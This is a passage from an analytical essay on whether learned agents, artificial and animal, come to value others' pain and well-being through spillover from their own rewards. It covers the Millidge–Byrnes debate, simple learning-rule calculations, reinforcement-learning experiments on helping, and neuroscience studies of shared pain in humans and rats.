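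A study by Han and colleagues, which Williams also reviews, could be adapted to test spillover more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to navigate a maze described in text, and they report an internal "functional welfare" axis. GOLD tiles earned a reward, MOLD tiles incurred a penalty, and each step on an ordinary path incurred a small penalty. After training, researchers could add a second player and let the model choose, in exchange for a small penalty, which tile that player lands on. A preference for GOLD would be weak evidence of spillover, because the model may have learned from human text that gold is better than mould and that one should help people. Researchers should therefore also train a copy with the GOLD and MOLD rewards swapped. If that copy accepts a penalty to put the other player on MOLD, the value it learned from its own rewards has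 spread to the other player.

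## Whether further learning removes that spread

An agent that has learned only from its own injuries will probably put some negative value on its neighbour's first accident. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes accepts this but thinks it hardly matters, because the agent goes on learning. The agent expects something bad, but nothing bad happens to it, so its learning rule adjusts that value as it would after any other wrong forecast.

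### Tofu, feta and Ahmed

Byrnes gives the example of tofu and feta, which look much the same and are both picked up with a fork, but taste different and are made of different things. If similarity were enough for value to spread, enjoying tofu would make people like feta more. Adults instead form separate opinions of the two.

Byrnes then compares eating tofu himself with watching his friend Ahmed eat it. He tastes the tofu and fills his stomach only when he eats it himself, and only then should he chew. No adult of sound mind confuses these situations either. He concludes that, unless evolution has added some special mechanism, a person's feelings about eating tofu should not directly affect her feelings about Ahmed eating it. The same applies to being comfortable or happy.

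Byrnes also makes the argument in terms of learning algorithms. "I eat tofu" and "Ahmed eats tofu" lead to different futures, so training a world model to predict what comes next must make their latent codes different enough to allow different forecasts. The value function then learns from reward, and training makes its output differ between regions of latent space that lead to different rewards. Byrnes gets a reward when he eats tofu and none when Ahmed does, so his value function should come to rate only his own meal highly.

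Millidge expects accurate prediction to bring the codes together, because being damaged has similar consequences for anyone, while Byrnes expects it to keep them apart, because the consequences for the agent depend on who is damaged. A code with a shared "damaged" feature and an ownership tag would fit both views. They would then disagree about whether the value function learns to use the tag. Learning this should be easy in a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the two speakers' emotions.

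A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that some feelings ought to transfer. If sliding a fork into tofu feels satisfying, sliding one into feta probably will too. Byrnes agreed, because the reason for the feeling applies to both foods. But someone who picks up tofu only because it tastes good has no reason to pick up feta, and Byrnes thinks human brains can tell these cases apart. A sociopath who sees Ahmed get punched might briefly think of being punched himself, then realise that this punch won't hurt him and carry on.

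This requires the agent to work out why it dislikes something and whether the reason still holds, which takes more than fitting a value function to past rewards. An agent that can do so might discard the mistake before any experience corrects it. In a similar example from Byrnes, a child who likes tofu may like the look of feta at first, but the feeling can fade as soon as someone explains that it is a different food.

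Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might, for at least one moment in early childhood, enjoy seeing somebody else get a hug. He says this overlap in motivation "doesn't even last five minutes". The overlap in meaning persists because the neurons that represent tofu, for example, are useful no matter who is eating it.

### How quickly a mistaken value fades

Suppose the agent assigns its neighbour's accident a value v, and no reward or penalty ever follows. A standard learning rule closes a fixed fraction η of the gap between forecast and outcome. One correction then gives

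v(new) = v + η(0 − v) = (1 − η)v,

and after n corrections the value is v₀(1 − η)ⁿ, where v₀ is the starting value. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the value falls below a tenth of its start after 22 corrections and below a hundredth after 44. With a learning rate of 0.01, falling below a tenth takes 230 corrections.

In the largest of Yoshida and Man's environments, a two-dimensional field, each agent has an accident about once every 2,000 steps while both agents can move. If an agent made one correction each time its neighbour had an accident, the 22 corrections needed to nearly remove the mistake would take a little over 44,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the 20 million steps of training.

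This calculation assumes that the neighbour's accident never affects the agent, even later. It also assumes that every accident produces the same code, that the agent updates by the full amount each time, and that it never stops learning. Finally, it treats the mistaken value as a separate number that the agent can correct without changing anything else.

That last assumption is wrong if the value spreads through a shared feature. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the agent's aversion to its own pain is split equally between "pain" and "pain and mine". Each time its neighbour gets hurt and nothing follows, the agent reduces the weight on "pain" by a tenth. This also makes it slightly underestimate how bad its own pain is. The next few times the agent is hurt, it corrects this by strengthening both weights equally, which reverses half of the reduction. The mistake therefore shrinks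 by 5% each time instead of 10%, and still falls below a tenth of its original size after 45 corrections, about twice as many as it would take without sharing.

### Millidge's replies

Byrnes first raised this objection in a comment on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, using the example of an agent whose only reward comes from eating chocolate. For a while, the agent expects a reward when it sees someone else eat chocolate. The reward doesn't come, and the agent eventually learns from the error to expect one only when it eats chocolate itself.

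But human adults do respond to other people's feelings, so something must keep further learning from removing that response. Byrnes considered three possibilities. The value function might be unable to detect whose state it is rating, which he thought would be difficult to arrange. Regularization, a penalty that favours simpler solutions, might preserve the response, though he didn't know how. He preferred the explanation that the brain recognises when a thought simulates someone else and can then withhold the error signal.

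Millidge replied that learning often does remove the response, since people become desensitized to strong experiences, good or bad, after watching others have them many times. Byrnes suspected that people who keep seeing painful things mostly learn to direct their attention elsewhere. Millidge thought this couldn't explain why people also get used to other people's pleasures, since they would have a reason to seek those pleasures out.

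For cases where the response lasts, Millidge suggested that the brain provides a real reward or penalty when the signal occurs. It might reward happiness at a friend's success and pleasure at an enemy's failure. This would solve the problem of the error signal, because the predicted reward would now arrive. But spillover would then explain only how the response starts, and its persistence would depend on whatever provides the reward. In people that might be an evolved drive, and in an artificial agent the designers or the environment would have to supply it.

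Another commenter doubted that gradient descent would preserve side effects that hurt performance. Flinching when somebody else gets hurt barely affects performance, so it might survive. But some rats give up food to avoid shocking another rat, and training should correct a change of plan like that much more strongly. The commenter predicted that humans evolved a tendency towards empathy, and that AIs without one wouldn't develop the same psychology.

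The size of the learning signal supports this prediction. Suppose helping reduces an agent's reward by 0.3 units and flinching reduces it by 0.001. Once the agent's value estimates are accurate, training discourages helping 300 times as strongly as flinching. Training therefore removes helping, which would benefit the neighbour, long before it removes flinching, which is harmless.

Millidge largely agreed. He thinks further training can turn the basic capacity into social or antisocial behaviour, depending on the rewards and the data. When other commenters argued that strong optimization would remove the effect, he wrote that the effect "will probably wash out". One commenter thought even fairly weak optimization would be enough, because telling self from other is easy and an agent has plenty of data for it.

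Millidge still considers the effect useful as a "hook" that designers could strengthen with suitable training objectives. To do so, they would have to limit the training pressure against it. One commenter doubted that anyone could measure this pressure in practice, while Millidge thought rough methods might work. Designers would also have to intervene while the agent still had some concern to strengthen, and that period could be very short.

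### What could preserve the mistake

An agent can't correct a mistake that it rarely has occasion to make. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses a closely related problem, in which an agent learns a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour as the intended one. In the paper's example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese will still do well in most mazes.

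Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, with success scored from 0 to 1, and training may end with any policy whose average success is within ε of the best possible. Let q be the share of training mazes in which going to the corner is wrong. Always going to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most q. If q is no greater than ε, training can therefore produce a mouse that goes to the corner and fails when developers put it in mazes where the cheese is usually elsewhere.

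In the case of spillover, the agent's selfish reward takes the place of the cheese, and concern for its neighbour is the unintended goal. If concern affects the agent's reward in only one training episode in a thousand, it reduces average success by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best result could therefore leave that concern intact. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and an indifferent agent would also come within 0.001 of the best result.

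Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a remedy that would probably remove spillover as well. An adversary chooses training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In their grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind reduced unintended goals compared with training on randomly chosen situations, but didn't eliminate them. If the agent's reward were selfish, the adversary would pick the situations in which helping most reduces that reward.

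#### Rare corrections with a penalty on weights

When corrections are rare, regularization can preserve spillover in a way that may answer Byrnes's question. Suppose the value function gives a weight a to "pain" and a weight b to "pain and mine", and the agent's own pain has a true value of −1. For every time the agent is in pain, it sees another in pain q times, with a true value of zero. With weight decay of strength λ, training minimises

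(a + b + 1)² + q·a² + λ(a² + b²).

The value of another's pain is a, and it settles at

a = −λ / [λ + (1 + λ)(q + λ)].

The table gives the result for λ = 0.01. The numbers are illustrative.

| How often the agent sees others in pain, compared with its own pain | Value of another's pain after unlimited training |
|---|---|
| Equally often | −0.01 |
| One tenth as often | −0.08 |
| One hundredth as often | −0.33 |
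| Never | −0.50 |

Even unlimited training doesn't always remove spillover. To rate the agent's own pain and others' pain correctly, the value function has to put nearly all the weight on "pain and mine", which incurs a larger penalty than dividing the weight between two features. If the agent rarely sees others in pain, the improvement in accuracy is too small to offset the larger penalty. This is the economy argument applied to values, and it explains lasting spillover better than similarity between codes does.

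But it mainly protects concern for beings the agent seldom sees in pain, whereas predicting others is most useful when the agent deals with them often. The network could also avoid most of the penalty by making "pain and mine" more active, since a stronger signal needs a smaller weight.

#### Errors that cost little

Many people still cringe when they see someone get punched in the stomach, although watching has never hurt them. Byrnes suggests that the brain updates only weakly after such false alarms because they do so little harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it makes sense to tense up every time, since one successful defence makes up for about 50 false alarms. He expects valence, the brain's judgment of whether a thought is good or bad, to be less prone to such errors, because he thinks the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons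 for it as for deciding when to cringe.

Weak updates alone only delay the correction. At a learning rate of 0.001, the mistaken value still falls below a tenth after 2,302 corrections. It can last indefinitely if the agent is occasionally right and learns more from those occasions. Suppose the agent uses a learning rate of 0.1 after a real blow and 0.001 after a false alarm. With a real risk of 2%, its estimate p settles around the point where the two kinds of update cancel out:

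0.02 × 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.98 × 0.001 × p,

which gives a risk of about 67%.

A neighbour's injury could be a warning of this kind, because whatever hurt the neighbour may still be nearby. The agent would then keep treating the injury as bad, but mainly because it expected to be hurt next. That expectation is at least as likely to make it run away as help. Designers would also have to build in the two learning rates, since ordinary training treats both kinds of error alike.

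#### A value function that can't detect ownership

A value function that receives no ownership tag can't learn to distinguish the agent's pain from anyone else's. If "pain" is its only input, the value settles at minus the agent's own share of the pain it encounters. If nine tenths of that pain is its own, the agent would rate everyone's pain at −0.9. In a crowd, where its own pain might be a tenth of the total, it would rate all pain at −0.1 and do little to avoid injury.

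Spillover would last in such an agent, but the agent would take very poor care of itself. If the tag were available anywhere in the network, training would strongly favour passing it to the value function, though designers could deliberately block that connection. Both effects would be milder with a readout that receives the tag but can't combine it with "pain", as in the earlier two-feature example.

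#### Training that stops or happens somewhere else

Developers usually fix a network's parameters before they deploy it, so any remaining spillover will last. This might be most likely in a language model. It learns about people in pretraining, and developers could then use reinforcement learning on tasks where only the model's own success matters. The model would then have few opportunities to learn that people's failures don't reduce its reward. But a network can adjust to new information without changing its parameters, so a capable model might learn this while in use.

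Whether a correction lasts can also depend on where it happened. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* (2025) describes agents that learned a response in one simulated setting and unlearned it in another. The response came back when the agents returned to the first setting. It was more likely to return when the agents' internal codes for position changed between settings, and distinct surroundings made that change more common. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (2021) had reported the same kind of return in a similar model.

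An agent might therefore learn that its neighbour's injuries have no consequences in one field, and still treat them as bad in another. The effect disappeared when the researchers turned off experience replay, in which an agent keeps retraining on stored memories. The comparison with spillover is also imperfect, because the agents had earned rewards for the original response in A, while a value that has only spread from the agent's own injuries was never supported by rewards.

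### Four ways to connect two agents

Yoshida and Man's experiments show what happens when learning continues and the agent's reward stays selfish. Their simplest game is based on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Two agents, the Possessor and the Partner, each have either high or low energy. At each step, high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner at each step, and the Partner can't act. The game restarts if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

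The researchers compared four conditions, with 20 training runs each.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the Possessor's own | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely passed food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | It rarely passed food |
| Affective | No | Yes, at half weight | It passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
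| Full | Yes | Yes, at half weight | It passed food mainly when the Partner needed it |

The drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. When a high-energy Possessor passes food, its own drive has a 10% chance of rising by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.29. If the Partner has low energy, the coupling gives the Possessor half of the Partner's improvement, or 1.47. If only the next step counts, passing food would be worthwhile at any coupling weight above 0.1. Even fairly weak spillover could therefore have produced helping here, if it had lasted.

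The Possessor might seem to have a selfish reason to help anyway, because the game ends if the Partner fails. But its reward depends on changes in its drive. Before discounting, the rewards in an episode add up to

β(D(start) − D(end)),

no matter how long the episode lasts. The Possessor loses nothing when an episode ends early, so the Partner's survival has almost no bearing on its reward.

The results were the same in the two larger environments. In the two-dimensional field, both agents can move and find food, but an agent that has an accident is stuck until the other feeds it. If it isn't fed, it runs out of energy after about 300 steps and the episode ends. The researchers trained a single set of parameters on both agents' experience, so the two agents had identical networks. Even so, they learned to help each other only when their drives were coupled.

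Other experiments used the decoder the Possessor had trained on its own expressions. The table shows how many steps episodes lasted in the five-position grid, with 95% confidence intervals. "Raw" means the Possessor's network received the expression itself, and "decoded" means it received the inferred energy. In the affective condition the network received neither, and the decoder only supplied the Partner's drive.

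| Input and decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, trained decoder | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Decoded, trained decoder | 342 ± 36 | | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Raw, untrained decoder | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Decoded, untrained decoder | 295 ± 26 | | 1,182 ± 791 |

Training the decoder clearly helped in the full condition. In the affective condition the intervals overlap, so the benefit is uncertain.

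These experiments are a weak test of spillover. The network received the Partner's state through a separate input and learned only from reward. It had no world model that had to predict both agents and might have developed a common code for hunger. Millidge's argument depends on such a code, so he could accept all of these results. Byrnes could accept them too, because any brief spillover early in training would have disappeared long before the final tests.

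A better test would show both agents to the network in the same format, for example from above, and train a world model to predict what each will do. Researchers would then train a value function on the first agent's accidents alone, introduce the second agent, and record the value the function assigns to each of the second agent's accidents as learning continues. If Byrnes is right, this value should start below zero and rise to zero at roughly the rate expected from the learning rule. If it levels off below zero, researchers could look for the cause by varying the weight decay and how often the second agent gets hurt.

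### When another's happiness pays

Concern for others can also last because it accurately predicts the agent's own reward. A commenter on *Against empathy-by-default* described a very social species whose members, especially the young, can rarely look after themselves. In that species, giving something to another, even a smile, makes an individual more likely to be fed. Others' well-being therefore predicts one's own, so an accurate value function should rate it as good. If another's recovery brings the agent an average reward of m, the value the agent assigns to that recovery settles at m instead of zero, however many corrections the agent makes.

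Byrnes doubts that this kind of concern would survive a change in the environment. He wasn't allowed to drive as a child, but he didn't go on believing that it was bad for him to drive, and he started as soon as he was old enough. By the same reasoning, someone who is kind only because it benefits them would stop when it no longer does, and perhaps turn on the other person. He attributes more dependable kindness to innate social drives.

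Matthew Barnett replied that in prosperous, peaceful societies most people learn that they rarely benefit from hurting others, and come to regard not hurting others as a moral principle, which they don't abandon as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes objected that people don't moralise other useful habits, such as wearing comfortable shoes or using a bookmark, and will drop them without hesitation if they have a reason to. Barnett agreed that only some habits become moral principles, and suggested that these are the ones that help people earn each other's trust.

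Some experimental evidence suggests that people can learn to value another's happiness this way. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (Zhang and Hackel, 2025) reports four online experiments with 1,500 adults in the United States. Another person's happiness predicted that some participants would gain money, while for others the relationship was reversed. Those who had gained from the other person's happiness later reported more empathy in new situations.

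Wachtel describes the procedure in *How the Brain Learns to Care*, published by the researchers' university. Participants watched a cartoon character play with a dog or fall off a bike, then saw a number showing their own gain or loss. People who had gained from the character's happiness worked harder for rewards while viewing the character's positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, and sometimes lost points if they chose one it liked. Those who had learned to associate its happiness with reward were more likely to choose that card anyway, or hesitated longer before choosing another.

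This isn't spillover in Millidge's sense, because the participants learned to value the character's happiness because of what it brought them. They presumably also had ordinary human empathy already. Some of the difference may come from the participants with the reversed relationship, who could have learned to dislike the character's happiness. But the experiments suggest that people can learn to value a state of mind, and that this value can carry over to scenes they haven't seen before and influence choices that require them to give something up.

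Wachtel reports that the effect remained strong after the rewards stopped. This seems to count against Byrnes's view that such concern ends when it no longer brings rewards, although a slowly fading value would look much the same at first. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 59% of the value would remain after five scenes without a reward. Participants who saw no further gains or losses might also have assumed that the old relationship still held. A stronger test would show participants the character's happy moments many more times while the number on the screen stayed the same, and measure whether their concern levels off or keeps falling.

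## What brains show about shared pain and shared value

Zhang and Hackel's participants presumably already had ordinary human empathy, which is the best reason to think that value can spread to others and last. If people's brains produce empathy with the machinery they use for their own pain, every step of the argument holds for at least one kind of learning system. Neuroscientists have tested this mostly with pain, because they can cause it repeatedly and reliably in a laboratory.

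### Overlap in brain scans

Singer and colleagues (2004), in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain*, scanned volunteers while they received a painful stimulus, and again while a signal told them that a loved one in the same room was receiving a similar one. According to the review *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, the loved one was the volunteer's romantic partner and the signal was a symbol on a screen.

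Two regions associated with the unpleasantness of pain, the anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, were active in both cases. Volunteers with higher empathy scores had more activity there. Regions that process the sensation itself, such as the sensorimotor cortex, were active only when the volunteers were hurt themselves. We would expect roughly this division if the brain reused its own pain machinery for others, with a common code for pain and additional activity that could tag the pain as one's own.

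However, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by detecting changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue that each contain thousands of neurons. If 500 neurons in a block responded to the volunteer's own pain and a different 500 responded to the partner's, the block would be active in both cases even though no neuron responded to both.

The two regions may also have been responding to something other than pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* that the same regions are among the most frequently active in brain scans of any kind. Parts of the cingulate thought to encode pain can be active even in people who have never been able to feel it. If one's own pain and a partner's pain share only a signal that something important has happened, that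 signal would not lead a value function to rate the partner's pain as bad, because good events can be important too.

Krishnan and colleagues therefore looked for patterns of activity across the whole brain. They applied painful heat at 46, 47 or 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed them pictures of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. An existing pattern for felt pain responded more to the highest heat than to the lowest in every participant, but it responded more to pictures of the worst injuries than to pictures of the mildest in only 32% of participants, when chance would give 50%.

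The researchers then trained a new pattern on the pictures and tested it on new people. It distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest every time, but its 64% accuracy on heat was not significantly better than chance. It relied partly on regions people use to think about others' thoughts, which looks more like a separate model of others than reuse.

This is strong evidence that seeing pain is not a weaker version of feeling it. The two could still share some neurons, because a pattern trained to predict one kind of pain can give little weight to activity that occurs in both. The pictures also differed from the heat in many ways, and nobody was being hurt while participants looked at them. But spillover requires something trained on one's own pain to respond to another's, and the first pattern failed to do this. Its response to the pictures was below zero, because looking at them activated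 regions whose activity lowers the pattern's pain score. A value function that detected felt pain in the same way would not have rated the pictured injuries as bad.

The overlap between brain responses to one's own pain and to other people's may vary from person to person. Up to a quarter of people say they feel pain when they see someone else in pain. *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) compared 40 such people with 25 others while either the participant or, supposedly, the experimenter received electric shocks. A classifier trained on brain activity was less accurate at distinguishing the participant's shocks from the experimenter's in people who reported feeling others' pain.

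A classifier trained to detect the participant's own pain could also detect the experimenter's supposed pain in three of the eight brain areas tested. But a classifier trained on the experimenter's pain couldn't detect even that pain better than chance, which makes any shared code hard to interpret. Both conditions also used the same lightning-bolt symbols to show the shock's strength, so some of the successful predictions may have come from the symbols.

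### Neurons that respond to both

Recordings of individual cells show differences that a scan can miss. Lee and Ko (2026), in *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex*, found that neurons in the cingulate associated with pain had different patterns of activity from those associated with itch. *Social Exclusion Amplifies Behavioral Responses to Physical Pain via Insular Neuromodulation* reports that separate neurons in the insula respond to physical pain and to social exclusion, although both experiences activate the same region in human scans.

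Some neurons respond to pain in both oneself and others. They are a kind of mirror neuron, which researchers first found in the parts of monkeys' brains that control movement. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge considers such cells unsurprising, because any good world model should learn features of an action that don't depend on who performs it. He compares them to neurons that respond to an object wherever it appears.

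Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, looked for neurons that respond both to a rat's own pain and to another rat's. They recorded from rats that watched another rat receive foot shocks. In other sessions, they hurt the observer with a heat laser or played a tone the observer had learned to associate with shocks. They followed 84 neurons through all the sessions, and 59 responded to the other rat's shocks. Of these, 28 also responded to the observer's own pain, while about three would be expected by chance.

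Only three of the 28 neurons also responded to the tone, so most were not responding to just any alarming event. However, the researchers played the tone a day later and may have lost track of some neurons by then. The rats also didn't squeak at the laser as they did at shocks, so the neurons weren't just responding to the sound of squeaking.

The researchers then trained a decoder to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the activity of 69 neurons. Without further training, it could also estimate the strength of the laser on the observer's own body, with a correlation of 0.66 between estimated and actual strength. A decoder trained on the observer's own pain did much worse at estimating the other rat's shock. Its correlation was 0.13, which was not significant.

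For spillover, the value function has to learn from the agent's own pain and then respond to another's, and this is the direction in which the decoder failed. It was designed to use as few neurons as possible, and the four it selected for the observer's own pain contained no information about the other rat's. When the researchers limited it to 11 neurons that responded to both, it worked in both directions. So the rat's brain contains a shared code for pain, but whether value spreads through it depends on whether the value function uses the shared neurons or others that represent the rat's own pain just as well.

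Rats respond strongly to another rat's shocks only if they have been shocked before. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that when a rat in pain hears itself squeak and jump, its brain links those sounds to its pain neurons. Later, the same sounds from another rat activate the same neurons. If this is right, the rat learns to read others from its own reactions, as Yoshida and Man's Possessor did with expressions. The rat would then model itself first and extend that model to others, as the economy argument assumes. Language models likely learn in the reverse order.

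### Changing the machinery

Even neurons that respond to both kinds of pain might only reflect the observer's distress without helping to cause it. To test this, researchers have to change the neurons' activity and see whether the response to others' pain changes too. Carrillo and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the cingulate cortex of six rats, and salt water into that of eight others. The rats given muscimol froze much less than those given salt water when another rat was shocked, but just as much when they heard the tone.

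The review *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* describes a similar experiment in mice. Removing certain calcium currents only in the cingulate left the mice unable to learn from watching other mice being shocked.

The muscimol experiment resembles the test proposed earlier for artificial agents, with the tone in place of the rolling ball. But the researchers didn't check whether silencing the region also reduced the rats' responses to their own pain. The drug also silenced every neuron in the area, including those that respond only to another's pain. The experiment therefore shows that the region is needed for the response to others' pain, but not that the shared neurons are.

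In humans, researchers can instead start by reducing a person's own pain. Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, gave about half of 102 participants a fake painkiller. The researchers told participants that the treatment would not affect the other person's pain, then had them rate shocks to themselves and to that person.

The fake painkiller lowered participants' ratings of their own pain by 0.79 standard deviations and of the other person's pain by 0.52. Participants who had received it also found the other person's shocks less unpleasant to watch, by 0.44 standard deviations, and had less activity in the cingulate and left insula both when they were shocked and when the other person was.

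In a second experiment, the researchers gave 50 people the fake painkiller and also gave half of them naltrexone, which blocks the brain's natural opioids. Naltrexone removed the fake painkiller's effect on both kinds of pain.

These results are better evidence than overlap in a scan, because changing one response also changed the other. But a fake painkiller works partly through expectations. Participants who had just felt a mild shock may have judged the other person's pain from their own. That would be a kind of reuse, but it wouldn't require shared pain neurons.

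Follow-up studies suggest limits to what is shared. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) compares pain with unpleasant touch and reports evidence that the role of opioids in empathy is specific to pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) reports no reduction specific to bodily sensation. This fits Singer and colleagues' view that people share the unpleasantness of pain more than the sensation.

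Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove participants' expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone and an inactive pill in separate sessions, and described both as aids to the brain scan. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but participants rated their own pain 0.43 standard deviations lower on it. Their ratings of how unpleasant it was to watch another person's pain also fell, by 0.36, while their ratings of how much pain the other person felt did not change significantly.

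The two responses moved together, as expected if they share a mechanism. The effects were small for a study of this size, though, and naltrexone made no significant difference to how long people could keep a hand in cold water. A technical fault left the brain scans unusable. Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and need independent replication, although other researchers have reported that the painkiller acetaminophen has similar effects on empathy.

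### From distress to help

A rat that freezes when another rat is shocked could be protecting itself from the same danger, but it doesn't help the other rat. Carrillo and colleagues call this response emotional contagion and distinguish it from empathy, which would require the observing rat to understand whose pain it is.

*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, a 2023 review, adds that observers don't freeze at exactly the same moments as the animals they watch, and don't copy their jumps. They are therefore more likely to be catching an emotion than imitating a movement. This emotion has valence in the sense that it steers the observer's behaviour, but not necessarily towards the other animal's good.

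Rats sometimes act in ways that look like concern. Millidge cites experiments in which they gave up food to avoid shocking another rat. *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* describes an early version in which rats pressed a food lever less hard when they saw another rat being shocked. But a rat might press less hard because it was frightened, even if it didn't care about the other rat.

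Freeing a trapped rat is harder to explain by fear alone. In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Breton and colleagues (2021) put rats near a restrainer that held another rat and had a door the free rat could open. Over two weeks of testing, six of eight rats learned to free a cagemate of their own strain and did so consistently, while none of another eight learned to free a stranger from an unfamiliar strain. Rats in earlier experiments had also freed strangers of their own strain, so familiarity doesn't fully explain the difference.

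On the last day, the researchers locked the door and then measured c-Fos, a marker of recent activity in neurons. Both groups had more activity than untested rats in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate, the regions associated with shared pain in human brain scans. Only the rats with a trapped cagemate also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation and reward. Activity there was higher in rats that had opened the door more often.

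This looks like a gap between the shared code and the value function. The trapped stranger affected the insula and cingulate, but apparently not the system that would have made freeing it worthwhile. The evidence is correlational, and the activity in the accumbens might reflect what the rats had learned about opening the door. The researchers also had no useful comparison with an ordinary reward, because only two of eight rats learned to open a restrainer containing chocolate. They did not test whether the activity in the insula and cingulate came from neurons that also respond to a rat's own distress.

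### Two explanations for the same overlap

Millidge thinks empathy comes from the general design of mammalian brains, in which the cortex learns a world model and deeper structures learn to predict reward from it. If so, nearly all mammals should show some empathy, and he argues that they do, as do birds, whose brains have a similar arrangement. Besides the experiments on rats, he mentions elephants and dolphins that care for injured companions, and apes that comfort the loser of a fight. Evolution may have strengthened or suppressed the basic response, for example through the hormone oxytocin, which is also involved in parental care.

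Byrnes expects further learning to correct any spillover, so he thinks lasting concern needs a specific evolved mechanism. In *Against empathy-by-default*, he allows that this mechanism may use the overlap in meaning between one's own states and others', and he expects that overlap to last. He develops his view in later essays, including *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and *Social drives 1* (2025), whose subtitle connects a "sympathy reward" with both compassion and dehumanization.

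An example, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how such a drive could prevent the correction. Suppose a shared pain feature p equals 1 when a neighbour is hurt, and an innate drive then gives the observer a reward of −s × p, where s depends on the relationship. The value function learns from this reward as from any other, so the value of the neighbour's pain settles at −s. It therefore stays at −0.5 for a friend with s = 0.5 and fades to zero for a stranger with s = 0.

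The drive has to take its input from the shared pain feature, not from the spillover. If the reward were half the value the observer currently assigned to the neighbour's pain, learning would still reduce that value, but half as fast.

Evolution also can't specify in advance which learned feature will represent pain. A drive could instead rely on built-in bodily reactions such as flinching, which Millidge thinks a separate circuit learns to predict. Byrnes has argued that the brain corrects false alarms from such a circuit only weakly, so the signal might last long enough to be useful.

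Both accounts therefore predict shared neurons for one's own and others' pain. Both can also explain why a painkiller reduces empathy, because it would weaken the shared signal, whether the value function uses that signal directly or an innate drive turns it into a reward. The pain experiments mostly test whether the overlap exists, while Millidge and Byrnes disagree about what keeps the overlap motivating.

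The spread of empathy among mammals doesn't settle this either, because mammals might share an inherited drive as well as a general way of learning. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues note that empathy probably evolved in connection with parental care. All mammals feed their young, and most birds care for theirs too.

Species that have the same kind of brain but live mostly alone would be more informative. One commenter on Byrnes's essay said some territorial mammals show no general empathy. If true, that would count against the view that learning alone is enough to produce empathy, unless those species have evolved a way to suppress it.

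### Rivals, envy and schadenfreude

Responses to outsiders and rivals are a better test, because spillover alone predicts a specific pattern. In the earlier linear example, the value of another's pain shrinks towards zero as the code for it becomes less like the code for one's own pain, but it doesn't become positive while the codes still have something in common.

Spillover can therefore explain a weaker response to outsiders, and Millidge predicts that people will empathise most with those who resemble them. But people can also feel the opposite of what another person feels, as in schadenfreude (pleasure at someone's misfortune) and envy (feeling bad about someone's success). A rival may be someone very similar, such as a sibling or a colleague with the same job, so spillover should be strongest in some of the cases where people have these opposite feelings.

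One commenter on Byrnes's essay described coming from behind to win a strategy game, imagining the opponent's dismay and feeling like laughing. The same commenter felt sorry for opponents who were trying hard and had no chance. The commenter could tell what the opponent was feeling in both cases but reacted differently, and a more accurate simulation of the opponent's feelings would not have changed either reaction.

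Millidge explains these cases by proposing a second process that overrides the first. He cites a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents, whose brains at first responded to the pain of both groups. Their response to the other group's pain then weakened, while their response to their own group's pain grew stronger. He argues that people must learn this suppression, because evolution can't encode in advance who will belong to which group.

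The early response fits automatic sharing. The argument about learning is weaker, because people could learn who their rivals are and still have an innate drive that determines how they react to them. In the example of an innate reward, setting s to −0.5 for rivals would make their pain worth +0.5. Bostock's flag, which blocks shared feelings for enemies, could explain indifference to a rival's pain but not pleasure in it.

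Envy and schadenfreude don't require a special drive. When two animals compete for the same food, one's success predicts the other's hunger, so an accurate value function will learn to rate a rival's success as bad. Zhang and Hackel's participants learned a similar association when a character's happiness meant they themselves would lose money. These emotions suggest that spillover isn't a complete explanation, but they are compatible with both an innate drive and ordinary learning from reward.

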